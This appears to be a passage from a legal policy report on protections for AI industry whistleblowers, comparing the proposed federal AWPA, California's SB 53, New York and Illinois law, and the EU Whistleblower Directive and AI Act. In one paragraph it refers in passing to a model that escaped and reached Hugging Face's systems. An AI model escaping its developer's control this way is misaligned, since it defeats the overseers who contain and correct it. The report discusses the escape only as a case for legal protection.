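Congress could get most of the benefits of a short list of recipients by creating one office for AI reports and leaving workers free to report to other offices. LawAI thinks any federal AI whistleblower bill should establish a formal reporting process, through a hotline or a designated office. This process would give workers an obvious place to go and some assurance that their report would reach people equipped to handle it.

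LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the host if the Biden administration's reporting requirements for frontier developers continued in some form. Those requirements would have given the bureau experience handling sensitive information about AI. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025, so the case for the bureau is now weaker. The host should still be an agency that already knows how to protect such information.

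The rail law is a partial model. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to create a process for anyone to report railroad security problems. The department must review each report, take appropriate steps to address the problem, and promptly acknowledge the report if the sender gives a name. The same section also protects railroad employees who report violations to other federal, state and local agencies, so the department's process is not their only protected route.

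The law also generally bars the Secretaries of Transportation and Homeland Security from disclosing a railroad employee's name without written consent. If they refer the matter for enforcement, they must give the name to the U.S. attorney general, but only after giving the employee reasonable notice. The restriction does not apply to state agencies, which is a weakness because the law encourages employees to report to them.

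An AI office would need a stronger duty to refer, because its reports would involve more agencies. The statute should require it to:

- send each credible report promptly to every federal or state office with the power to act on it
- tell the worker where the report has gone, unless that would endanger an investigation
- withhold the worker's name from other offices unless she consents or the law requires disclosure
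- compare new reports with earlier ones about the same company

Congress generally cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program, so it could not simply impose confidentiality rules on them. It could instead let the office withhold sensitive details from any state agency that has not agreed to protect them. The agency would still learn of the problem and could ask for more. Deadlines for responding to reports would also help, since an administration that disliked a state AI law might otherwise leave reports about it unanswered. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies acknowledge reports and give substantive feedback within fixed periods, citing the European Union's limits of seven days for acknowledgment and three months for feedback. They also want agencies to publish anonymized data on how many reports they receive, how long the reports take to handle and what happens to them.

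Reporting channels would work only if the offices receiving reports had enough staff to assess them. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. At that staffing level, the about 24,980 tips the SEC received in the 2024 fiscal year would come to 500 to 830 per person, or two or three every working day. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips because the industry is smaller, but each could take an expert much longer to assess.

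Beri and Baker recommend that the office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and that it invest in cybersecurity to protect people's identities. They also suggest financial rewards, modeled on programs that pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips produce. These rewards would do little for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, since there would be no penalty to share. Beri and Baker's proposed advice service would help that person more. It would help potential whistleblowers work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and Congress could extend it to questions about danger and about which office to contact. The advice would be more useful if the law also protected anyone who followed it in good faith, even if a court later disagreed with the office.

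LawAI's more restrictive option would repeat Dodd-Frank's mistake by protecting only reports to the central office. A better rule would protect a worker who reasonably believed the recipient had authority to investigate the problem, act on it or pass it on. The AWPA has a similar rule for reports to colleagues, and Congress could apply it to public officials by adding one clause.

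## How does European law define AI breaches, and when does it protect going public?

European law protects workers who report breaches of a long list of EU laws, which since August 2, 2026, has included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The protection doesn't extend to dangers in general, so workers who report a grave risk that involves no breach of a listed law are covered only if a member country has broadened its own rules. European law does protect some workers who go to the press, which the AWPA and the Great American AI Act draft would not.

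### What counts as a breach

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member countries must write into their own laws. It covers breaches in ten areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and network security, and an annex lists the EU laws that count in each. It also covers breaches of the EU's competition, state-aid and financial-interest rules.

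A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the "object or the purpose" of a listed rule. For example, a developer might split a training run between two subsidiaries so that neither seems to cross the computing threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties. An employee could report the scheme even if a loophole made it lawful. The AWPA has no equivalent to this second kind of breach.

Workers can also report breaches that are very likely to occur. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. A worker who makes a reasonable mistake about which laws the Directive covers is therefore still protected.

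The Directive covers contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. It also treats canceling a service contract as retaliation and can protect the firm a whistleblower works for. An AI developer therefore could not lawfully drop an outside testing company because one of the company's staff had reported the developer, but California law allows developers to do this.

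### When protection for AI Act reports began

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. The article took effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted less than a month earlier, delayed many of the Act's other duties but did not change Article 87 or the general start date.

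| Part of the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain AI practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Whistleblower protection | August 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

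The delays matter to whistleblowers because a company can't breach a duty that doesn't apply yet. Until December 2027, an employee who finds that a hiring tool lacks the safeguards for high-risk systems will need to identify some other breach, perhaps of data protection law.

Article 87 did not protect anyone who reported a violation of the original bans during their first 18 months. The Commission acknowledged this gap when it opened a reporting tool in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Some reports already qualified for protection under the EU's product safety, consumer or privacy laws (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026), but a worker would have needed to find the right law.

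There may still be a gap in national law. Directives generally don't bind private employers by themselves, so a worker normally sues under her own country's law. The AI Act did not add itself to the Directive's annex, so a company could argue that a national law copied from the annex doesn't cover reports of AI Act breaches. The worker could answer that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member country. She has the better argument, but a country could avoid the dispute by naming the AI Act in its whistleblower law.

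### AI risks that remain outside

The AI Act does not regulate every dangerous use of AI. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it excludes:

- systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes
- systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research
- research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions

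Suppose the engineer with the biological-weapons memo works in Europe. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate those risks. If her company releases the model in Europe without assessing and mitigating them, she has a breach to report. If the company is still testing the model and has no plans to release it, she may have no breach to report, even if the test results are alarming.

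The exclusion for testing could also cover an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee might argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because a model that has escaped onto the internet is being tested in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials rather than accidents. The escape might still break other laws. The employee could also be protected if she reasonably believed the AI Act applied, even if a court disagreed.

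The Directive lets member countries fill these gaps by protecting reports about other subjects. Ireland's law covers dangers to anyone's health or safety, and France's covers threats to the public interest. The engineer could therefore have a claim in Ireland or France for a report that the Directive alone would not protect.

### Reports to the company and to authorities

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Countries have to encourage workers to use this channel first if it is likely to work and they see no risk of retaliation. But the Directive, unlike New York's section 740, lets workers go straight to an authority.

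Each country designates the authorities that receive external reports. They too have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. An authority that can't deal with a report must send it securely to one that can and tell the worker. An American AI office would need a similar duty to refer reports.

European law protects people who report to EU bodies in the same way as people who report to national authorities. This includes people who report AI Act breaches to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models.

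### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office launched its online whistleblower tool in late November 2025. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can submit a report and documents anonymously in any official EU language, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

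According to Pingen, the office promises a first response within seven working days and feedback within three months, or six in some cases. The option to report anonymously is especially useful here because the Directive lets each country decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Whistleblowers who report anonymously are still protected if the company later identifies them.

The AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities. It alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also makes it responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore usually handles a developer's own chatbot, while a national authority handles a hiring tool that a small company builds on someone else's model.

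A worker who reports first to the wrong authority may face a delay. A national authority that suspects a violation by a company the EU's AI Office supervises can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

An employee who wants to report a dangerous model should use the whistleblower tool rather than the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. The complaint tool is open to the public, but it requires complainants to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about the main duties for general-purpose models.

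An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, since the AI Act binds foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. But the ban on retaliation works through European countries' laws, so it probably would not stop an American employer from firing her. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) suggests that American insiders may qualify for SEC protection but should consult a lawyer before making contact.

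### When a worker can go public

The Directive protects a worker who discloses a breach publicly in any of these situations:

1. She reported it to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline for feedback.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
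3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

If the engineer's company breached the AI Act by releasing the biological-weapons model, she could probably rely on the second condition and go to a newspaper immediately. If the release broke no listed rule, the Directive would not protect her for giving the interview, no matter how imminent the danger was.

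The first condition is riskier because it depends on what the authority did, which she may not know, and because "appropriate" is as vague here as in the AWPA's danger clause. The vagueness does less harm in the Directive, since it affects only whether she is protected if she goes public. Her earlier report to the authority stays protected either way.

### The proposal to protect public disclosure in the AWPA

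The AWPA's list of recipients leaves out the press and the public, and courts would probably enforce that limit. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley, which has a very similar list of recipients, did not protect two auditors who had spoken to a newspaper.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to change this. They argue that under the bill, workers must choose between using official channels that may not work and losing all protection by going public. Two of the proposal's four authors, Ganz and Koch, gave the opposite advice in their good-practice guide the same month, writing that protecting public disclosure "is unprecedented in the US, so we would not recommend it".

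Protection for going public is unusual for private-sector workers, but Congress would be extending a protection that federal employees already have. The Whistleblower Protection Act covered Teresa Chambers's remarks to the *Washington Post* about traffic accidents. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on overnight flights.

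The proposal is broader than the European rule in several ways:

| | Whistleblower Directive | Proposal for the AWPA |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report that failed | Must have gone to an authority | Can have gone to the company or an authority |
| Time to wait | Three months, or six in justified cases | "A reasonable period" |
| Urgent danger | Must involve a breach | No violation of law needed |
| Official channels won't work | Reporting to an authority is risky or unlikely to succeed | Reporting to the company or an authority would be futile, or lead to retaliation or concealment |
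| Limits on content | Must reasonably seem necessary to reveal the breach; rules on classified information still apply | No classified information |

The proposal is right to cover urgent dangers that break no law, but its other two conditions are too loose. Read literally, they would let an employee go to the press without contacting any agency if she reasonably expected her manager to retaliate. Many whistleblowers could claim this, since retaliation was common in the cases Beri and Baker studied. Except in urgent cases, Congress should protect going public only if a report to an authority has failed or the employee has good reason to think one would fail.

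### Dangerous details and trade secrets

The main objection to protecting public disclosures is that they could spread dangerous information. If the engineer published the prompts that made the model help with a biological weapon, readers could use them before the company fixed the problem. The proposal's exclusion for classified information would rarely prevent this, because a private company's test results usually aren't classified.

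The Directive's necessity test is better but incomplete, because the engineer could argue that nobody would believe her without the prompts. An American law should therefore also exclude details she could reasonably be expected to know would help someone cause the harm, such as working prompts, laboratory instructions or model weights. She could still tell the public that tests had found a biological-weapons risk and that the company had released the model anyway.

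Security flaws call for more caution, because announcing that outsiders can copy a model's weights could attract thieves. Security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the law could require whistleblowers to do the same unless the company or an authority refuses to act.

Trade secrets create a separate problem that the proposal does not address. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover newspaper interviews, so the company could sue the engineer for giving one, or argue that the interview was not a "lawful act" under the AWPA. The Directive avoids this problem by treating a disclosure that meets its conditions as lawful under EU trade-secret law. Congress could add a similar immunity, limited to the information needed to explain the danger.

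Gitau and colleagues also present public disclosure as an alternative to burdensome regulation, since companies could innovate freely while their staff alerted the public to risks. Poppy Alexander's warning against using whistleblowers as a substitute for regulation applies here too, and a newspaper can't order a company to withdraw a model.

### Keeping a list of laws up to date

The EU's list makes coverage fairly clear for a worker whose subject is on it, but new laws have to be added one at a time. The AI Act's bans took effect long before the protection for people who reported violations of them, which shows how easily the timing can go wrong. Legislatures should start whistleblower protection no later than the duties it supports, as Illinois has done.

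The AWPA's description of covered violations would need updating less often, because a new federal AI statute would qualify automatically. But it would lead to more disputes about which breaches are connected with AI. The Directive reduces the equivalent problem by protecting whistleblowers who make reasonable mistakes about its scope, and Congress could copy that rule however it chose to define violations.

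The Directive also required the Commission to report by December 17, 2025, on whether to extend it to more laws or subjects. Until the EU adds a general danger clause, an engineer's protection for reporting a lawful but dangerous model will depend on which country's law applies to her.

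## Is it better to write a whistleblower law for AI or to amend the general one?

States should amend their general whistleblower laws, since those in California, New York and Illinois need only modest changes. Congress should pass a law specific to AI, because it has never enacted a general whistleblower law for private industry. Either kind of law can still fail if it defines the employers and workers it covers too narrowly, and the history of Sarbanes-Oxley shows that this mistake can take a long time to correct.

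### Four reports under five laws

The table applies five laws to four reports. The AWPA would be a federal law for AI, and SB 53 is a state law limited to frontier developers. The other three are general state laws, two of which have danger clauses. The table assumes the worker is an employee in the state whose law she uses, the developer in the first report is large, and the hiring tool breaks that state's own AI law.

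| Law | A California developer breaks its safety framework | A model poses a serious danger but breaks no law | Weak security exposes model weights | A hiring tool breaks a state AI law | Government recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWPA (proposed) | Only if this also breaks federal law or fits the danger clause | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, for state-of-the-art systems | Only if the tool also breaks federal law | Federal agencies, Congress; state agencies unclear |
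| SB 53 | Yes, for covered employees | Covered employees only, for catastrophic risks | Covered employees only, if the lapse breaks the framework or creates a catastrophic danger | No | State attorney general, federal authorities; Congress unclear |
| Section 1102.5 | Yes | No | Only if the lapse breaks a law | Yes | Any government agency; individual members of Congress unclear |
| New York section 740 | Probably | Yes, for dangers to health or safety | If theft would endanger health or safety, or the lapse breaks a law | Yes | Any federal, state or local body, usually after telling a supervisor |
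| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Unclear | Yes, for dangers to health or safety | If theft would endanger health or safety, or the lapse breaks a law | Yes | Any government agency |

Each law also protects a report to the worker's own supervisor, as long as the subject qualifies.

The first report is uncertain in New York and Illinois because an engineer there would be reporting a breach of another state's law.

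The AWPA handles weak security best, because it doesn't require the worker to predict what a thief would do with the model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text on FindLaw, includes a developer's "storage" of a model, so careless storage can qualify. But the worker must connect it to one of the listed disasters, such as a stolen model that helps someone build a biological weapon. If she can't, she needs a violation to report instead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, so an employee could check whether the company does what its framework says.

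The New York and Illinois laws protect only reports about the employer's own conduct, so for the hiring tool, it matters whether the worker's employer made the tool or used it. If an engineer at a software company finds that a customer is using its tool to reject applicants illegally, her employer could argue that only the customer broke the law.

Section 1102.5 has a different weakness, which affects every "yes" in its row. According to FindLaw, it does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". A developer could say that it fired an engineer for giving its test results to the attorney general, not for reporting a violation. Federal law grants her immunity from liability for disclosing a trade secret in this kind of confidential report, but the immunity provision does not mention dismissal. SB 53's whistleblower section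 has no trade-secret exception, so a covered employee would do better to sue under it.

### What happened to Sarbanes-Oxley claims

Gitau and colleagues cite Sarbanes-Oxley as a warning against narrow definitions. They write that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. The figure comes from an October 2010 letter to the department from Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the law's whistleblower section.

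The press release accompanying the letter, reprinted by the Quad Cities newspaper River Cities' Reader (2010), implies that all the dismissals had this cause. The letter says "many" and gives no number.

The total is about right. By June 30, 2010, the department had dismissed 1,066 claims, upheld 25 and overseen 230 settlements, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), an investigative news organization. Workers won about 2% of the claims the department decided. OSHA wanted to count settlements as wins, which would raise the rate to 19% of all resolved claims. Workers' lawyers objected that some settlements gave a fired employee little more than a letter of recommendation.

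None of these figures shows how many workers lost because of a narrow definition. Employers' lawyers said that many claims were weak. One woman sued under Sarbanes-Oxley after complaining about a ventilation hazard, and a judge dismissed her claim because her complaint had nothing to do with fraud. The law's list of covered violations didn't include the hazard she reported, so a broader definition of an employer would not have helped her.

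*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, gives a better idea of the causes. Moberly coded every decision that OSHA and the department's judges made on these claims in the law's first three years, more than 700 in all. OSHA found for the worker in 13 of 361 cases, and the judges in 6 of 93. Among the cases that workers lost, OSHA rejected 66.7% on legal grounds without deciding whether the company had retaliated, and the judges rejected 95.2% that way.

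Those legal grounds include missed deadlines, which accounted for 18% of the losses at OSHA and a third of those before the judges. The definitions, including those of a protected report and a covered employer, can therefore explain at most about half of the losses at OSHA and three-fifths of those before the judges. Moberly found that the judges consistently refused to protect employees of private subsidiaries and contractors, wanted very specific reports, and often required the fraud to involve securities.

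OSHA also seems to have been strict with workers whose claims did fit the law. When it decided whether the report had led to the punishment, it sided with the worker only 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judges. Moberly thinks OSHA misapplied a burden of proof that Congress had designed to favor workers, partly because the agency lacked money for investigations.

OSHA's record under its other whistleblower laws was also poor. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009) called for better data and oversight. According to the Office of Senator Patty Murray, OSHA's figures showed that workers got a favorable outcome in only 21% of more than 1,800 cases in 2007. If that figure counts settlements, workers did about as badly under all these laws together as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Better definitions in the AWPA would therefore not be enough, because it would send complaints to the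 Department of Labor, which includes OSHA.

### The 2010 repair and *Lawson*

Congress fixed the subsidiary problem in July 2010, eight years after it passed Sarbanes-Oxley, when the Dodd-Frank Act extended the earlier law's whistleblower section to any subsidiary or affiliate whose finances appear in a public company's consolidated accounts. Gitau and colleagues describe this as a response to the senators' protests, but the letter they cite came more than two months after the Act. They may still be right, because the senators had made the same complaint to the Labor Department in September 2008.

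The 2010 law also extended the deadline for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint from 90 days to 180, as Moberly had recommended. Many claims had failed because they missed the old deadline, so Congress should lengthen the AWPA's 90-day deadline too.

Contractors' employees had to wait longer. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, who worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds, sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act barred public companies and their contractors from retaliating against "an employee". The federal appeals court in Boston read this to mean only an employee of the public company. But almost no mutual fund has employees of its own, as Justia's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) explains, so this reading would have exempted the entire industry.

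The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2014 by 6 votes to 3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. It held that the Act protects the employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors. Fear of retaliation was the main reason employees of Enron's contractors had kept quiet, so a law that excluded such employees would have missed much of its purpose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the majority's reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

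Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the Enron scandal, yet it took more than eleven years to establish that the Act protected people in the position of Enron's outside accountants. An AI law could also leave the protection of outsiders unclear, because AI companies, too, rely on outsiders for work that exposes wrongdoing.

### What an AI law does better

LawAI argues that a law written for AI would make whistleblowing more prominent and reduce workers' uncertainty. Someone already protected by California law might come forward only after seeing a news story about a new statute. This is plausible, but LawAI offers no data for it.

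A general law can also require employers to publicize it. Section 740 requires every New York employer to post a notice in "easily accessible and well-lighted places", according to the New York State Senate, but this does little for a researcher who works from home. SB 53 requires companies to periodically give remote workers an equivalent notice, but only if they are covered employees, who are probably the people at the company most likely to know about the law already.

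The second argument for an AI law is that the industry silences people in unusual ways. Sayidali and colleagues think good whistleblower laws respond to the methods a particular industry uses, as securities law eventually did. Pay is their clearest example. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. A remedy that replaced only salary could therefore omit $245,000 to $317,000 for each year of lost work. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not "wages".

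However, a well-written general law can also cover lost equity. Section 740 lets a court award "lost wages, benefits and other remuneration", which is broad enough to include it. An AI law that provided only "back pay" could be less useful.

Many AI researchers depend on their employer to sponsor their visas, but neither the AWPA nor SB 53 mentions immigration status. The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois treat threatening to report a worker to immigration authorities as retaliation. But firing a worker on a sponsored visa can do as much harm, since she may then have to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such a worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. Only Congress can do that, but it could do so for whistleblowers in every industry, not just AI.

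Fewer features need AI-specific drafting than supporters of an AI law suggest. Those that do include the security of model weights, access for outside testers, and a government office with technical staff. An anonymous internal channel at each large developer might also be easier to require in an AI law, because a similar duty for every small business would be expensive.

The final argument for a separate AI law is political. LawAI observes that whistleblower protection has been less controversial than other AI regulation, and that some prominent opponents of Wiener's previous bill supported an early version of SB 53. Legislators can also pass a narrow bill without deciding whether every hospital and warehouse worker should have the same rights.

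State experience does not clearly favor either approach. California and Illinois have passed AI-specific whistleblower rules, and New York and Illinois have added clauses covering reports of danger to their general laws. A bill aimed at one industry gives that industry a strong reason to lobby for exceptions. An early version of California's SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers. LawAI called that coverage close to ideal, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

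### The cost of extra definitions

A worker who wants to use SB 53's danger clause has to get several definitions right. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that a court would agree with her on each of four points: her company is a frontier developer, she is a covered employee, the risk is of a catastrophic kind, and the danger is specific and substantial. If the four are independent, the chance that a court would agree with her on all of them is about 41%, compared with 80% if the last were the only requirement.

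The numbers are invented, but a real company can challenge a claim like hers on any of the four points, and the worker's lawyer has to warn her about each. Many workers lost Sarbanes-Oxley cases at this stage, before anyone had decided whether the company had punished them for speaking up.

Definitions based on technology also become outdated. Before SB 53 was a year old, California legislators were considering a bill to cut its computing threshold to a tenth. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the main definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The revenue test also lags, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains one of the world's most capable models could avoid the duties of a large developer until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

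The AWPA avoids the worst of these problems because it has no computing or revenue threshold and covers nearly every employer. Its main vulnerable terms are "artificial intelligence" and "state-of-the-art". Congress could reduce that risk by protecting a worker who reasonably believes the technology she reports on meets the definition, even if a court later disagrees.

### People who test models for someone else

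Outside evaluators are the clearest case in which ordinary employment terms don't fit the AI industry. A developer often gives an independent group access to a model before release, sometimes under an unpaid partnership. The group's researchers may learn that the developer published only the favorable results or set up the tests in a way that understated the model's capabilities. Gitau and colleagues point out that these researchers are not the developer's employees or contractors, so the AWPA would not stop the developer from retaliating against them.

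*Lawson* and the law for employees of federal contractors, both cited as precedents for covering evaluators, don't fit very well. Both stop a contractor from punishing its own staff. The AWPA would already stop an evaluation group from punishing its researchers, because the group pays them. An evaluator also needs protection from the developer, which can cut off her access, refuse to work with her again or drop the whole group. The European rule that treats canceling a service contract as retaliation is a much closer precedent.

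*Lawson* also suggests that simply adding the word "contractor" to an AI law may not be enough. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) notes that the Court mentioned several possible limits on its ruling without deciding whether to adopt them. One would count a company as a contractor only if its work lasts for "a significant period of time". An evaluation before a model's release may take a few weeks, so a law should say explicitly that short engagements count.

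Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. This covers unpaid testers and excludes ordinary users of a public chatbot. But it would also cover a bank that tries an unreleased product and then has a contract dispute with the developer. The wording in Ganz and Koch's guide is better. It covers third parties that help assess, manage or address critical risk. Congress could combine the two by protecting anyone who receives access in order to test, evaluate or audit a system.

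The remedies need changing too. Double back pay is worth nothing to an academic who was never paid. A court could restore her access to the model under the AWPA's provision for "any other appropriate remedy", but it would be safer for the law to list this remedy explicitly. The developer should still be able to end access for a good reason, such as a tester sharing her login or leaking the model, and the "contributing factor" test already allows for this.

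General state laws don't solve the problem either. Section 740 covers people who work for pay and individual contractors, so an unpaid academic would probably have no claim. Section 1102.5 goes somewhat further for agency workers because it treats a "client employer" as an employer. A client employer is, broadly, a business that uses a labor contractor's workers for its regular work on its own premises. A tester sent by a staffing agency to a developer's office may therefore have a claim against the developer, but a researcher at an independent evaluation group who works from the group's own office probably would not.

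### Amending a state's general law

The main advantage of a general law is that a worker doesn't have to know whether her employer is a frontier developer or her software is AI. New York revised section 740 before ChatGPT existed, but the law covers dangerous models. It will also apply to risks that no AI statute anticipates, and to companies, such as DNA synthesis laboratories, that combine AI with other dangerous technology. A general law is more likely to survive if Congress preempts state AI laws.

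General laws also have drawbacks. Their exceptions, like the one for trade secrets in Section 1102.5, come from other disputes and can work badly in an industry where most evidence of danger is confidential. Their danger clauses usually mention health and safety but not national security. Employers in every industry also have a reason to oppose an amendment, and some will fear that ordinary workplace complaints will turn into lawsuits about danger. The requirement that a danger be substantial and specific should exclude most of those complaints, but companies would still have to pay lawyers to argue that they don't qualify.

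For California, the benefits outweigh these costs. Section 1102.5 is already familiar to courts and to employment lawyers, and a few changes would close its main gaps:

- Add reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.
- Let workers report a danger to any colleague with authority to address it. The present text refers to authority over a "violation or noncompliance", which a lawful danger is not.
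- Narrow the trade-secret exception so that it does not affect confidential reports to the government.
- Cover independent contractors.

The first change would also give the engineer and her colleague in sales the same protection for the same warning about a biological weapon, even if a court considered only one of them a covered employee. SB 53 would still be useful for its transparency duties, notices and internal channels.

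New York and Illinois need to change less. New York should ban contracts that prevent reports. Illinois already bans policies that restrict reports, and it should extend that ban to contracts and to restrictions on reports of danger.

### A general federal law

Moberly told Congress in 2007 that its approach to whistleblowers was "rifle-shot", protecting them one topic at a time, according to testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. By 2010, the Labor Department was handling complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and at least 15 other whistleblower laws.

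Lawmakers have tried at least once to replace this patchwork. According to Murray's office, Representative Lynn Woolsey, a California Democrat, said after the GAO's 2009 review that she would reintroduce a bill to expand and simplify protection for private-sector workers who expose their employers' illegal actions. Congress never enacted such a law.

In theory, a general federal law would be the best of the four designs. If it copied section 740's list of violations and dangers, it would cover all four reports in the table, though the one about weak security would still need a link to public safety or a broken law. It would protect the engineer in Texas as well as her colleague in California, and it would not need to define AI.

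AI workers could wait a long time for a general law, and a model that can help with a biological weapon is a good reason not to wait. Congress should pass the AWPA first, with the needed fixes, and write its terms so that a later general law could reuse them. "Substantial and specific danger" would work in any industry, whereas "covered employee" in SB 53 makes sense only alongside that law's list of critical safety incidents.

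An AI law must also leave the general laws intact. Otherwise a company could argue that legislators who gave special rights to some AI workers meant to deny them to the rest. SB 53 rules out that argument and lets workers combine its remedies with those of other state laws, according to FindLaw. The AWPA lacks a savings clause and should have one that does the same for both older federal statutes and state law.
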